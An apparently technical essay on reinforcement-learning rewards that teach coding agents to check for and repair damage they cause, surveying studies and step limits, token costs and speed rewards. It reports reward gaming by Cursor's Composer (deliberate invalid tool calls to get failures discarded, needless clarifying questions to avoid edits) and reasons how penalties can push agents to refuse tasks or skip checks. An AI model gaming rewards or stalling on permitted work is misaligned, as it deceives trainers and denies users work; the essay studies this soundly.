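Deletion alone would undervalue many sensible checks. Suppose the agent runs `git status`, sees only `billing.py` in the list and finishes. Removing the check changes nothing, so its credit is zero, but the agent might have repaired the page if the list had included it. To find out, the developer can replace the output with one that shows an unexpected change and see whether the agent investigates. If it carries on regardless, it was not using the check to look for damage.

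These comparisons take a lot of compute. With eight continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a check that turns a likely failure into a success, but not one that raises the success rate by a few points. It would take less compute to save a copy of the project just after the hazard has fired and run the comparisons only from there, where a relevant check should make a large difference.

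### Crediting one check in a long rollout

A coding rollout may contain a hundred tool calls, of which one is the check that exposed the damage. If every token receives the same advantage, training credits the check no more than the ninety-nine other calls. Charges and refunds can separate them if the algorithm scores each action by the rewards that come after it. For the billing task, with the task reward arriving at the end, the remaining rewards are:

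| Point in the rollout | Agent repairs the page | Agent leaves the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before it formats everything | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| just after it formats everything | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| just before it finishes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Before formatting, an agent that chooses the careful command can expect 1.0, so formatting everything looks like a mistake whether or not a repair follows. After the damage, checking for it leads to 1.4, while finishing without checking leads to 1.0. Training can then discourage the careless command and reinforce the check in the same rollout.

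The comparison only works between rollouts in similar situations. After twelve tool calls, one agent may have damaged the page while another is still reading `billing.py`. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that long rollouts rarely pass through identical states, so a step often has no counterpart to compare it with. Its method, ReBel, has the agent record its beliefs about the environment before each action, as a fixed list of true-or-false statements, and compares actions taken under the same stated beliefs. For a planted hazard, a more direct solution is to start the whole group of rollouts from one saved state, which *SWE-Shift* makes possible.

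ReBel also rewards accurate beliefs:

$$r_{\text{belief}} = \frac{\text{checkable beliefs that the next observation supports}}{\text{all beliefs that the next observation can check}}$$

If the evidence arrives later, the method credits the step where the agent first stated the belief. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ReBel completed 93.2% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, 20.4 percentage points more than with training on the final result alone. It also reached that baseline's final score in about half as many updates.

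Delayed credit would suit an agent that writes "only `billing.py` will change" and looks at the project ten calls later. ReBel leaves a belief out of the reward until an observation can confirm or refute it. That is fair when the environment chooses what the agent sees, but a coding agent sees the style page only if it looks. The agent could avoid losing reward for a false belief about silent damage by never looking, so the developer would have to test the belief against the environment's records at the end.

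Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't reward reflection itself. Their agent can reflect on its progress and backtrack, which removes an unreliable stretch of work from its context and leaves a short note on what went wrong. A copy of the model acts as a teacher and receives a hint based on the full history and the outcome, with the answer hidden. Training moves the agent's reflections closer to what the teacher would have written. A separate update rewards whole rollouts for final success, so the agent doesn't keep a style of reflection that sounds wise but doesn't help.

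LoongReflect did better than training on outcomes alone in mathematics and on questions that require several searches. But its backtracking changes only the agent's memory. A coding agent that backtracked this way would lose its memory of running the formatter, but the style page would still be damaged.

### What published rewards for reflection and verification achieved

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to reward an agent directly for finding and correcting its own mistakes. The agent labels its thinking with types such as planning, exploration or reflection. Programmed rules then reward actions that contribute to solving the problem, and training combines these rewards with one for final success. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 83.6% of the tasks in the hardest set, which differed from its training tasks. The researchers also report fewer redundant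 actions and better recovery from errors.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) gives results for a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO, in the second row, credits each step separately but has no special reward for reflection. ScienceWorld consists of text-based school science experiments.

| Training | ALFWorld, easiest level | ALFWorld, hardest level | ScienceWorld, easiest level | ScienceWorld, hardest level |
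| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| final success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 48.0% | 25.8% | 4.7% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |

RLVMR's advantage over training on final success alone is largest on the hardest ALFWorld tasks, which gives some support to the idea that a habit could carry over to unfamiliar situations. RLVMR also needed fewer training epochs, 100 against 150. But it rewards planning and exploration as well as reflection, so the table doesn't show how much rewarding reflection contributed. These text games also describe the result of each action, whereas a coding agent has to check the result itself. In the same study, a reward designed by a search procedure beat RLVMR at every level, which suggests that hand-written rules for good behaviour can be improved on.

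Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, separate the reward for good intermediate work from the reward for the result. After a rollout, fixed rules examine items such as calculations, quotations and versions of a program, then assign a score to the step that produced each one. The total reward is

$$r = wE + (1-w)P$$

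where $E$ scores the final answer, $P$ is the sum of the step scores and $w$ sets the balance. $P$ can't exceed 1, which limits what an agent could gain by producing more items to examine. For the first 50 updates $w$ is 1, so only results count, and afterwards the program draws a random $w$ for each group.

If an item fails its test and the agent later corrects it, the failure stays on record, but the corrected version can earn its own credit. This resembles penalizing the agent for damage and removing most of the penalty after a repair, because the agent has a reason to correct the mistake and a stronger one to avoid it.

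The researchers tested the balance with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Here they scored the steps by comparing the agent's evidence with the known correct evidence.

| Reward | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| no reinforcement learning | 46.78% |
| evidence only | 47.27% |
| final answer only | 57.73% |
| both | 61.40% |

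Rewarding good evidence alone barely improved the answers, but it added 3.67 points when the result was also rewarded. Training with the combined reward gave a score of 60.18% when the fixed rules replaced the known evidence, compared with 58.28% when a language model judged the steps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the rules raised the score from 47.96% to 49.57%. By analogy, a reward for checks is probably worth adding to a reward for a clean final state, but is probably a poor substitute for it. None of these tasks let the agent damage anything, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a reward for checks would help with self-caused damage.

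Step scores also help when all the rollouts in a group succeed, because the rollouts can still score differently. But if the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, a tiny bonus for checks or a tiny penalty for an extra tool call can dominate training on easy tasks.

### Agents that avoid making edits

Penalizing an agent for damage can teach it to make fewer edits instead of better ones. Cursor saw something similar while training its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns these reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. It also reports two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores.

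In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor solved this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen sharply.

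Neither case involved a penalty for damaged files, but the incentive is the same. An agent that makes no changes gets 0, while one that tries and fails can get less than 0. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the agent completes a hard task 20% of the time but leaves damage 50% of the time. Its average reward for trying is $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.05$, so it does better by doing nothing. On an easy task, a rollout that completes the task but leaves damage still gets 0.5, so the agent has no such reason to hold back.

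A larger charge gives the agent more reason to avoid tasks. In deployment, damage can be far worse than a failed task, and a developer might raise the charge to 5 and the refund to 4 to reflect this. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and leaves damage in 20% would then average −0.1, so it would score higher by refusing work that it usually completes. The final-state score $T(1-u)$ never goes below 0, so it doesn't create this problem, but it also can't score a lost database lower than a spoiled style page.

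A developer can reduce the pressure to avoid acting by placing hazards in tasks that the agent usually completes, and by scoring an unnecessary refusal or question as low as a damaging failure. Some training requests should be ambiguous, so that the agent still has a reason to ask. Tracking how often the agent edits files, as Cursor did, would also help, because the damage rate can fall simply because the agent is doing less.

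An agent can avoid risky actions without refusing a task. It might stop using formatters and migration scripts and rewrite everything by hand, which takes longer and introduces other mistakes. The editing rate would stay the same, so the developer would also need to track which commands the agent uses.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when real users supply the reward, since cheating in a simulation earns it a higher score. After an update to Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' projects rose by 2.28% and the number of dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Such signals could penalise damage that users notice, including kinds that no developer thought to plant. They would not reflect the formatter's change to the style page until somebody read it, and by then the model might be many versions newer.

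## Teaching checks through demonstrations and prediction of tool output

Even a well-designed reward for repairs can't reinforce a check that the agent never makes. If 2% of rollouts contain a check for side effects, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.02)^8 \approx 0.15$$

If 30% of rollouts contain the check, the chance rises to about 94%. By the formula Hu and colleagues derived, the check would also spread about 11 times faster from 30% than from 2%, given the same gap in success rates.

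Developers can fine-tune the model on examples of checking before reinforcement learning begins, so that it checks more often from the start. This supervised warm start makes the demonstrated actions more likely even if the model wouldn't have chosen them on its own. Developers can also train the model to predict what its tools will return. This might help the agent recognise a result it didn't intend, although it doesn't demonstrate any checks.

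### Examples built around mistakes

Most demonstrations come from experts or successful runs, so they contain few mistakes and give an agent little to imitate when something goes wrong. In *STeCa*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built examples around mistakes in two household simulations, ALFWorld and VirtualHome. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate expert runs, then let it explore from points along those runs. After each action, the agent played out the rest of the task five times, and the action's score was the share of those attempts that succeeded. An action counted as a mistake if it scored lower than the expert action before it.

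GPT-4o then received the history, the mistaken action and the expert's action, and wrote a thought that led from the mistaken action to the expert's. Each training example contained this thought, the expert's action and the rest of the expert's run. A final stage gave more weight to examples that corrected larger deviations. The scores are noisy because five attempts at a success rate near 50% have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The method must therefore have flagged some harmless actions.

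The researchers compared STeCa with IPR, the strongest earlier method they tested, on ordinary tasks and on tasks where the history already contained a mistake.

| Test tasks | IPR, ordinary | STeCa, ordinary | IPR, after a mistake | STeCa, after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirtualHome, familiar | 67.6% | 69.6% | 73% | 83% |
| VirtualHome, new | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61% | 70% |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 70.3% | 74.3% | 75% | 86% |
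| ALFWorld, new | 74.7% | 76.1% | 71% | 80% |

The ordinary and after-mistake tests use different tasks, so only the gaps between the methods are comparable. STeCa's lead was 1 to 4 points on ordinary tasks and 9 to 11 points after a mistake, which suggests that it taught the agent to recover. The quality of the examples also mattered, since success on the ordinary tasks fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points when the agent rather than GPT-4o wrote the corrective thoughts.

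However, STeCa's training examples end the history just before the mistake and replace the mistake with the correction. The agent therefore practises reconsidering an action it hasn't taken, which is closer to checking before acting than to inspecting the result.

### Learning to judge a result

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUI-Reflection* that fine-tuning on nearly error-free runs can weaken any ability to reflect that a model already has. They train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to operate phone apps, and include mistakes in the history it sees. In the first exercise, action verification, the model sees the screen before and after an action, along with a stated purpose, and judges whether the action achieved it. In the negative examples, the purpose belongs to a different action. In the other exercises, the model chooses the action that would undo a given step,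 or tries again to find something on the screen after learning that its earlier attempts were wrong.

The researchers then turn successful recordings into complete examples of recovery. They either change the user's goal so that a correct action becomes a plausible mistake, or insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. In both cases, a language model writes the next step, in which the agent notices the problem and responds. The mistake is part of the input and only the response is a training target, so the agent doesn't practise making the mistake.

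Changing the goal of a recorded run would work well for coding agents. Suppose an agent ran `ruff format` because the user wanted the whole project formatted. If the developer changes the request to formatting only `billing.py`, the same command becomes a mistake, and the unwanted changes are already in the files. The example can then continue with `git status`, `git diff` and a careful repair. A developer should also include examples in which the check finds nothing and the agent finishes, or the agent may learn that every check ends in a repair.

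When the corrective step is to press "back", Wu and colleagues assume that the phone returns to its earlier screen. This shortcut would be risky for a coding agent, because running `git restore` may delete the user's edits as well as the damage. The developer should instead run each repair and record what it does.

GUI-Reflection then has the agent practice on 215 task templates across 11 live apps. When an attempt fails, an automatic process finds the first wrong step, then writes a correct action for that step and a reflection for the next one. This gives the agent training examples based on its own mistakes. However, a phone agent receives a new screenshot after every action, so this training teaches it to interpret evidence it already has, while a coding agent would also need to learn to request that evidence.

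### Trying the actions an expert didn't choose

A demonstration shows what happened after the expert's action but not what other actions would have done. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to each state in the expert's runs, try several alternative actions proposed by the agent, and record the results. In ALFWorld, this turned 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 records of an action and its outcome.

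The researchers use these records in two ways, neither of which needs a reward. In one, the model learns to predict the outcome of each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In the other, it compares the outcomes, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns to produce the explanation followed by that action. These are the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

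| Task | Imitation alone | With prediction | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, after reinforcement learning | 93.8% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner, which involves planning trips | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Berkeley multi-step tool use | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The observed outcomes seem to be essential. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives did, success fell from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. This suggests that an explanation used to teach checks, such as "I should run `git status` because the formatter may have changed other files", should come from a run in which the formatter did change other files.

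The method could also teach an agent not to check. In one published ALFWorld example, the agent has to put two books on a bed and has just reached a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book, while the alternatives include examining the desk and examining a drawer. The model's explanation describes both as "unhelpful", and the prediction examples teach it that examining the desk returns "Nothing happens."

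That is correct for this task, but the same thing would happen in a coding project if the expert never checked for side effects. Any check among the alternatives would become an example of what not to do, even if it had revealed damage, because the explanation must always favour the expert's choice. The demonstrations must therefore come from an expert who checks when it is worthwhile.

Training a model on examples first doesn't guarantee that it will keep making the checks. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning nearly eliminated tool calls that the model had learned from examples, because those calls made its answers worse. Examples can make a check common enough for reinforcement learning to evaluate, but the reward determines whether the model keeps using it.

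### Predicting what the terminal returns

Training normally ignores the tool output in a rollout except as context for the agent's next action. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, make that output a training target as well. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

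The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}$, is ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's own tokens, weighted by group-relative advantage. In the second term, $x_t$ is a token that the terminal returned, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to it given all preceding tokens. This second term gets smaller as the model assigns higher probability to the actual output.

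The sum covers $O'$, the output of the commands themselves, and excludes the harness's warnings about badly formatted calls, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. Dividing by $|O|$, the length of all the tool output including those warnings, keeps long outputs from dominating. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The second term needs no extra rollouts and very little extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities while processing the rollout.

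When every rollout in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from the reinforcement learning term but still learns from the prediction term. Such groups were common in the experiment, where often fewer than 15% of the smaller model's rollouts succeeded. The researchers trained models on 8,770 command-line tasks and compared ECHO with the same reinforcement learning without the prediction term.

| Starting model | Held-out training tasks, without prediction | With prediction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, without prediction | With prediction |
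| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert runs | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The Terminal-Bench scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first model's gain there could be due to chance, but the 14-billion-parameter model's gain probably isn't. ECHO also made the models much better at predicting terminal output in another model's rollouts, while reinforcement learning alone barely changed this ability.

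Predicting the immediate output doesn't help with silent damage, though. `ruff format -q` returns no text and exit code 0 whether or not it changes the style page, so a model can predict that output perfectly without predicting the damage. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) makes the related criticism that the information needed for a good decision may be sparse or implicit in the next observation, or spread over earlier steps. In the billing example, the model could learn about the damage only from the output of a later command such as `git status`. If only 2% of rollouts run that command, training on prediction has the same shortage of examples as reinforcement learning.

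One of ECHO's own experiments points to this limit. Shrivastava and colleagues took a trained model, removed the reward and continued training it only to predict terminal output. With malformed tool calls filtered out, its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. The researchers suspect that the third set depends more on files, settings and processes that the terminal output doesn't show. The output doesn't show side effects either.

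Choosing which outputs to predict could make the problem better or worse. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains on only some steps, because using all of them can give too much weight to redundant or uninformative results. A developer could use such a filter to favour the outputs of checks over thousands of empty ones. By contrast, *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to decide which parts of an output to predict. If an agent ignored the style page in the list of modified files, this method might leave that line out of the prediction training.

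### Prediction before reinforcement learning

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) added prediction to the warm start instead. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on 50,000 terminal rollouts from a stronger model. One version of each model learned only the actions, while the other also learned to predict the terminal output, with actions and output weighted equally. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no prediction term.

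In the results, one attempt means the average success rate, and 16 attempts means the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds.

| Model and test | Actions only | Actions and output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| same, 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| same, 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |
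| 4 billion parameters, code editing, one attempt | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, code editing, one attempt | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The larger model became slightly less reliable on a single Terminal-Bench attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once, instead of 21. The researchers attribute this to exploration, since the model trained on both kinds of token kept more variety in its commands after reinforcement learning. Raising the randomness of the action-only model to match didn't close the gap, so the kind of variety mattered as well as the amount.

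More variety could make rare checks appear more often, but most of the extra variety came late in each command, where the agent chooses options and file paths. The first few tokens, which decide between `git` and `ruff`, were about equally predictable in both models. An agent that varies its commands this way is more likely to avoid the damage by running `ruff format billing.py` instead of `ruff format` than to add a `git status` it wouldn't otherwise have run.

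Fine-tuning on actions alone also made the model worse at predicting terminal output, while fine-tuning that included output prediction made it better. The output had to match the action, however. In a control experiment, the researchers paired actions with output from unrelated rollouts. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on these mismatched pairs solved 3.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks per attempt, compared with 7.9% for the model trained on correct pairs, and it repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52%.

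After reinforcement learning, the properly trained models repeated a failed command less than 1% of the time, with or without output prediction. Those errors were visible, so the figures don't show whether prediction helps an agent notice a problem that produces no error message.

### Prediction in place of looking

Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, use predictions to choose an action before running it. They point out that an agent can't make several payments and keep only the correct one. Their method, DyMo, trains a small Cohere model to write a tool call and then predict the environment's response. The tasks are single-turn and come from an earlier version of the Berkeley leaderboard. The environment's response is either a message that the call passed the benchmark's test or an error.

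After supervised training on past logs, the model predicted pass or fail correctly for 93.6% of calls, although only 72.8% of its own calls succeeded. When no tool suited the request, it declined to call one 76.3% of the time, up from 58.1% without prediction data. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with prediction in both stages scored 86.7% overall, compared with 80.2% for the model trained without it in either.

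The model can then draft several calls, predict the result of each and run only the most promising. In separate measurements, this raised the score from 84.3% with one draft to 88.4% with 64. When the model could also refuse if no draft looked likely enough to succeed, it refused between 13% and 24% of requests, and at least 94.5% of the calls it made were correct.

Predicting whether a call will pass a test is a sensible substitute for trial and error when actions are irreversible, but a weak substitute for checking afterwards. The prediction would miss side effects that the test doesn't cover. Even an error rate of 6.4% would be too high to find damage that occurs after 2% of actions. Guo and colleagues also found that failures became scarce as the model improved, which biased it towards predicting success, though it wrongly rejected many correct calls as well. A coding agent that rarely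 does damage would likewise have few failures to learn from.

*ObsSpec* (2026) trains a separate model to predict tool output to speed up reinforcement learning. It keeps updating that model on real output from each new batch of rollouts, because the predictions become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that stopped inspecting its environment would lose this source of correction.

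### Whether prediction encourages checks

Training an agent to predict tool output could plausibly help it notice unintended changes, but the prediction loss doesn't reward it for running the commands that reveal them. If an agent expects `git status` to list only `billing.py`, a line listing the style page would contradict that expectation. If the agent gave that line a probability of 1%, the prediction loss on it would be about 4.6, compared with 0.1 for a line it considered 90% likely. The surprise could prompt the agent to investigate, but only if it had run `git status`.

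The opposite worry is that an agent confident in its prediction will skip the check. Sometimes it would be right to. In the earlier ordinary task, a check was worth 0.0128 of a completed task when the chance of damage was 2%. If the agent can tell that a particular command has only a 0.2% chance of doing damage, the check is worth about 0.0013 and is probably a waste. If the chance is 50%, the check is worth 0.32. An agent that predicts damage accurately should therefore check less often after safe commands and more often after risky ones. The danger is that an agent that has seen the formatter return no errors a thousand times will conclude that it did no harm, even though a command can do damage without returning an error.

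The experiments don't settle which effect is stronger, because none of them measured how often agents inspected the environment after changing it. They support the narrower claim that predicting output can improve task success and make later reinforcement learning more productive. The indirect evidence about inspection is mixed, and it comes from counts of turns and commands that don't separate checks from other commands. With ECHO, the smaller Qwen model took 19.8 turns per Terminal-Bench task instead of 24.3, while the larger model took slightly more turns than it did without ECHO. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, the model trained to predict output issued fewer commands over more turns, so it had more chances to read a result before acting again.

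ECHO's tests of different weights provide the clearest warning. At $\lambda = 0.2$, four times the value used in the main experiments, training could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. An agent like that has little reason to run a command that might reveal unexpected damage. ECHO reports no such collapse at the normal weight, so the risk seems manageable. Developers who want checks should still reward the agent for what its checks reveal, rather than rely on prediction to produce them.

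## How step limits, token costs and speed rewards discourage checks

Training often discourages extra tool calls, so an agent may stop checking even when its checks reveal real damage. Developers cap the number of calls in a rollout, subtract reward for tokens, or favour rollouts that finish quickly. They have good reasons, since long rollouts use a lot of compute and users don't like to wait. But these rules discourage a check as much as any other call, and most checks find nothing wrong.

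### Step limits

Imagine a harness that stops every rollout after 40 tool calls, and a task that needs 32 calls, 12 of which are mutating actions.

| When the agent checks | Calls used | Calls left for repairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | 32 | 8 | passes if it did no damage |
| once, at the end | 33 | 7 | passes unless it misses damage |
| after every second mutating action | 38 | 2 | passes if any repairs take at most two calls |
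| after every mutating action | 44 | none | fails |

Suppose a task requires twelve mutating actions and the step cap leaves room for one check but not twelve. An agent that checks after every mutating action always fails, even if it did no damage, because it runs out of steps. If 2% of mutating actions do damage and the grader fails damaged projects, an agent that never checks still passes about 78% of the time. One check at the end raises this to about 96%, assuming it reveals damage 80% of the time and the agent can then repair it. Training should favour the single check if the agent ever tries it, but will favour not checking if every rollout contains either twelve checks or none.

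A cap can discourage checks even when there is usually room for them. Attempts at the same task vary in length, and one more call causes a failure only if the rollout would otherwise have finished exactly at the cap. Suppose a rollout without checks is equally likely to need any number of calls from 21 to 44. Of these 24 lengths, 20 fit within the cap without a check and 19 fit with one, so the check lowers the success rate by about 4 percentage points. That is roughly three times the 0.0128 it was worth in the earlier ordinary task. If no attempt needs more than 30 calls, the cap doesn't penalize the check at all, so caps discourage checks mainly on long tasks.

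The effect also depends on how training handles rollouts that are cut off. When Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, they gave zero reward to rollouts that ran out of tokens but excluded those that ran out of time. Zero reward discourages everything in the rollout, including any checks that used up the tokens. Exclusion avoids this, but the agent then learns only from the faster rollouts, which probably contain fewer checks. Exclusion could also encourage stalling, much as Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when Cursor discarded the examples that contained them.

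Cursor kept overlong rollouts when training Composer 2, after small experiments showed no benefit from excluding them. Composer 2 also summarises its work when a task gets long and continues from the summary, so fewer rollouts reach the length limit.

### Charges for tokens and tool calls

A length penalty makes the agent pay for effort well before it reaches any cap. The one in Composer 2's training is

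$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The effort $x$ is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool output, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

A single `git status` can therefore raise $x$ through the tokens in the command, the tokens in its output, the number of calls and often the number of turns. A long `git diff` raises $x$ more because it prints more. Penalizing tool output might also teach the agent to silence its tools. For example, running Ruff with `-q` saves a few tokens but hides the number of files it reformatted, which would have been a clue that something was wrong in the billing example.

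The cost of a little more effort is the slope of the curve:

$$C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

The penalty's slope falls as $x$ grows, so the same check adds less to the penalty in a long rollout. With the illustrative values $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, one more unit of effort adds about 0.47 to the penalty at $x = 3$ and about 0.10 at $x = 99$. If the developer multiplies the penalty by 0.05 before subtracting it, and a check takes one unit of effort, the check lowers the reward by 0.024 of a completed task in the short rollout and 0.005 in the long one. A check with a value of 0.0128 is therefore worth running only in the long rollout.

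Cursor chose this shape for the penalty because users notice extra effort more on an easy request than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. That makes sense for waiting times, but short tasks can still be risky. Deleting a directory takes one call, and the penalty discourages checking the result more strongly than it would during a long refactoring. A training setup that also has a cap could discourage checks on long tasks too.

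A small penalty for extra effort can outweigh the benefit of checking. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared workflows for coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The agents followed prompts and received no training. The workflow with supplied verification tools scored highest and used the most resources in every setting. With GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, it scored 74.78, against 73.09 for the next-best workflow. If those scores were rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, a penalty above 0.017 for the extra effort would outweigh the gain. The gap could understate the value of checking, because agents without the tools sometimes wrote their own checks, which may have narrowed it.

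Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often failed to use a larger allowance later, and kept their reasoning short even on complex problems. It calls this length overfitting. If the same happens with tool calls, an agent that learns to skip checks under a tight budget could go on skipping them for users who would pay for them.

### Rewards for finishing sooner

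The oldest way to favour speed is discounting, which multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step the agent takes. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this factor, with a value from 0 to 1, in its formal description of a coding agent's task. There is no discount when $\gamma = 1$, but when $\gamma = 0.99$ each extra step reduces the reward by 1%.

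In the ordinary task, a check raises the expected reward from 0.98 to 0.9928. It is worth one extra step only if

$$\gamma \times 0.9928 > 0.98$$

so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.987. Discounting also counts steps and ignores how long they take. A `git status` that finishes in a fraction of a second costs the agent as much as a test run that lasts twenty minutes.

MiniMax's *Forge*, a description of the system that trained the company's M2.5 model, argues that rewarding only correctness produces agents that are correct but slow. So MiniMax adds a reward based on how long a rollout takes relative to a reference. That time includes generating tokens, running tools and waiting for other agents, which gives the agent a reason to work in parallel.

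Such a reward could penalize quick checks relatively lightly. In an invented example, the deduction is 0.1 times the rollout's duration divided by a reference time of 300 seconds. A `git status` that adds three seconds, including the model's time to read the output, lowers the reward by 0.001. A test run that adds a minute lowers it by 0.02. With each check worth 0.0128, the agent should keep the `git status` and drop the test run.

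The push towards parallel calls is more of a problem, because an inspection has to wait for the action it inspects. If the agent sends the formatter and `git status` as parallel calls, `git status` may run before the formatter has changed any files. Composer 2 learned to make several calls in parallel under its length penalty, which is efficient when reading files but unsafe when checking an edit. Running `ruff format -q && git status` as one command avoids this, since the shell runs `git status` only after the formatter has succeeded.

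Moonshot uses a different measure of time, which it calls critical steps. In its parallel system, a main agent can hand parts of a task to several subagents at once. Each stage counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

If the main agent takes one step and three subagents take 10, 7 and 4, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, because only the longest subagent run is added. The second subagent could make three more checks without changing the total, but one more check by the first would raise it to 12. A limit on critical steps therefore leaves room for checks that run alongside slower work. Kimi reports that running subagents in parallel reduced total running time by 80% in internal tests, and that searches across many sources needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical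 steps to reach a given level of performance. These searches consist mostly of reading, so the results don't show whether subagents that edit shared files would check their work.

Training can make an agent faster without making its work visibly worse. When Jackson and colleagues tested Composer 1.5 on real users, latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%, more edits stayed in place and fewer users complained. They don't break down the fall in latency, so Composer may have become faster by making more parallel calls, writing less or checking less. The feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, too soon to include damage that a user finds the following week.

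### Training that doesn't wait for slow rollouts

Speed can affect training even when it isn't part of the reward. In asynchronous training, many workers run rollouts at the same time, and the trainer updates the model as results come in. Quick rollouts can then have more influence than slow ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write machine-learning programs. On one text-classification task, the programs' running time fell sharply during training. The model settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

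Their explanation starts from how many samples of an action the trainer receives. If the model chooses action $x$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(x \mid s)$ and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, the number of samples in a training period of length $T$ is about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}$$

If the agent is equally likely to finish at once or to run a test suite first, and the second option takes three times as long, the first contributes three times as many samples. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each action's update by its duration:

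$$\Delta t_k \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) \cdot \hat{A}(s_k, a_k)$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the action's estimated advantage, and the gradient term is the change to the model that would make the action more likely. The duration in the update cancels the duration in the sample count. In practice, the researchers also divide by the average duration in the batch, so that one very slow action doesn't produce a huge update.

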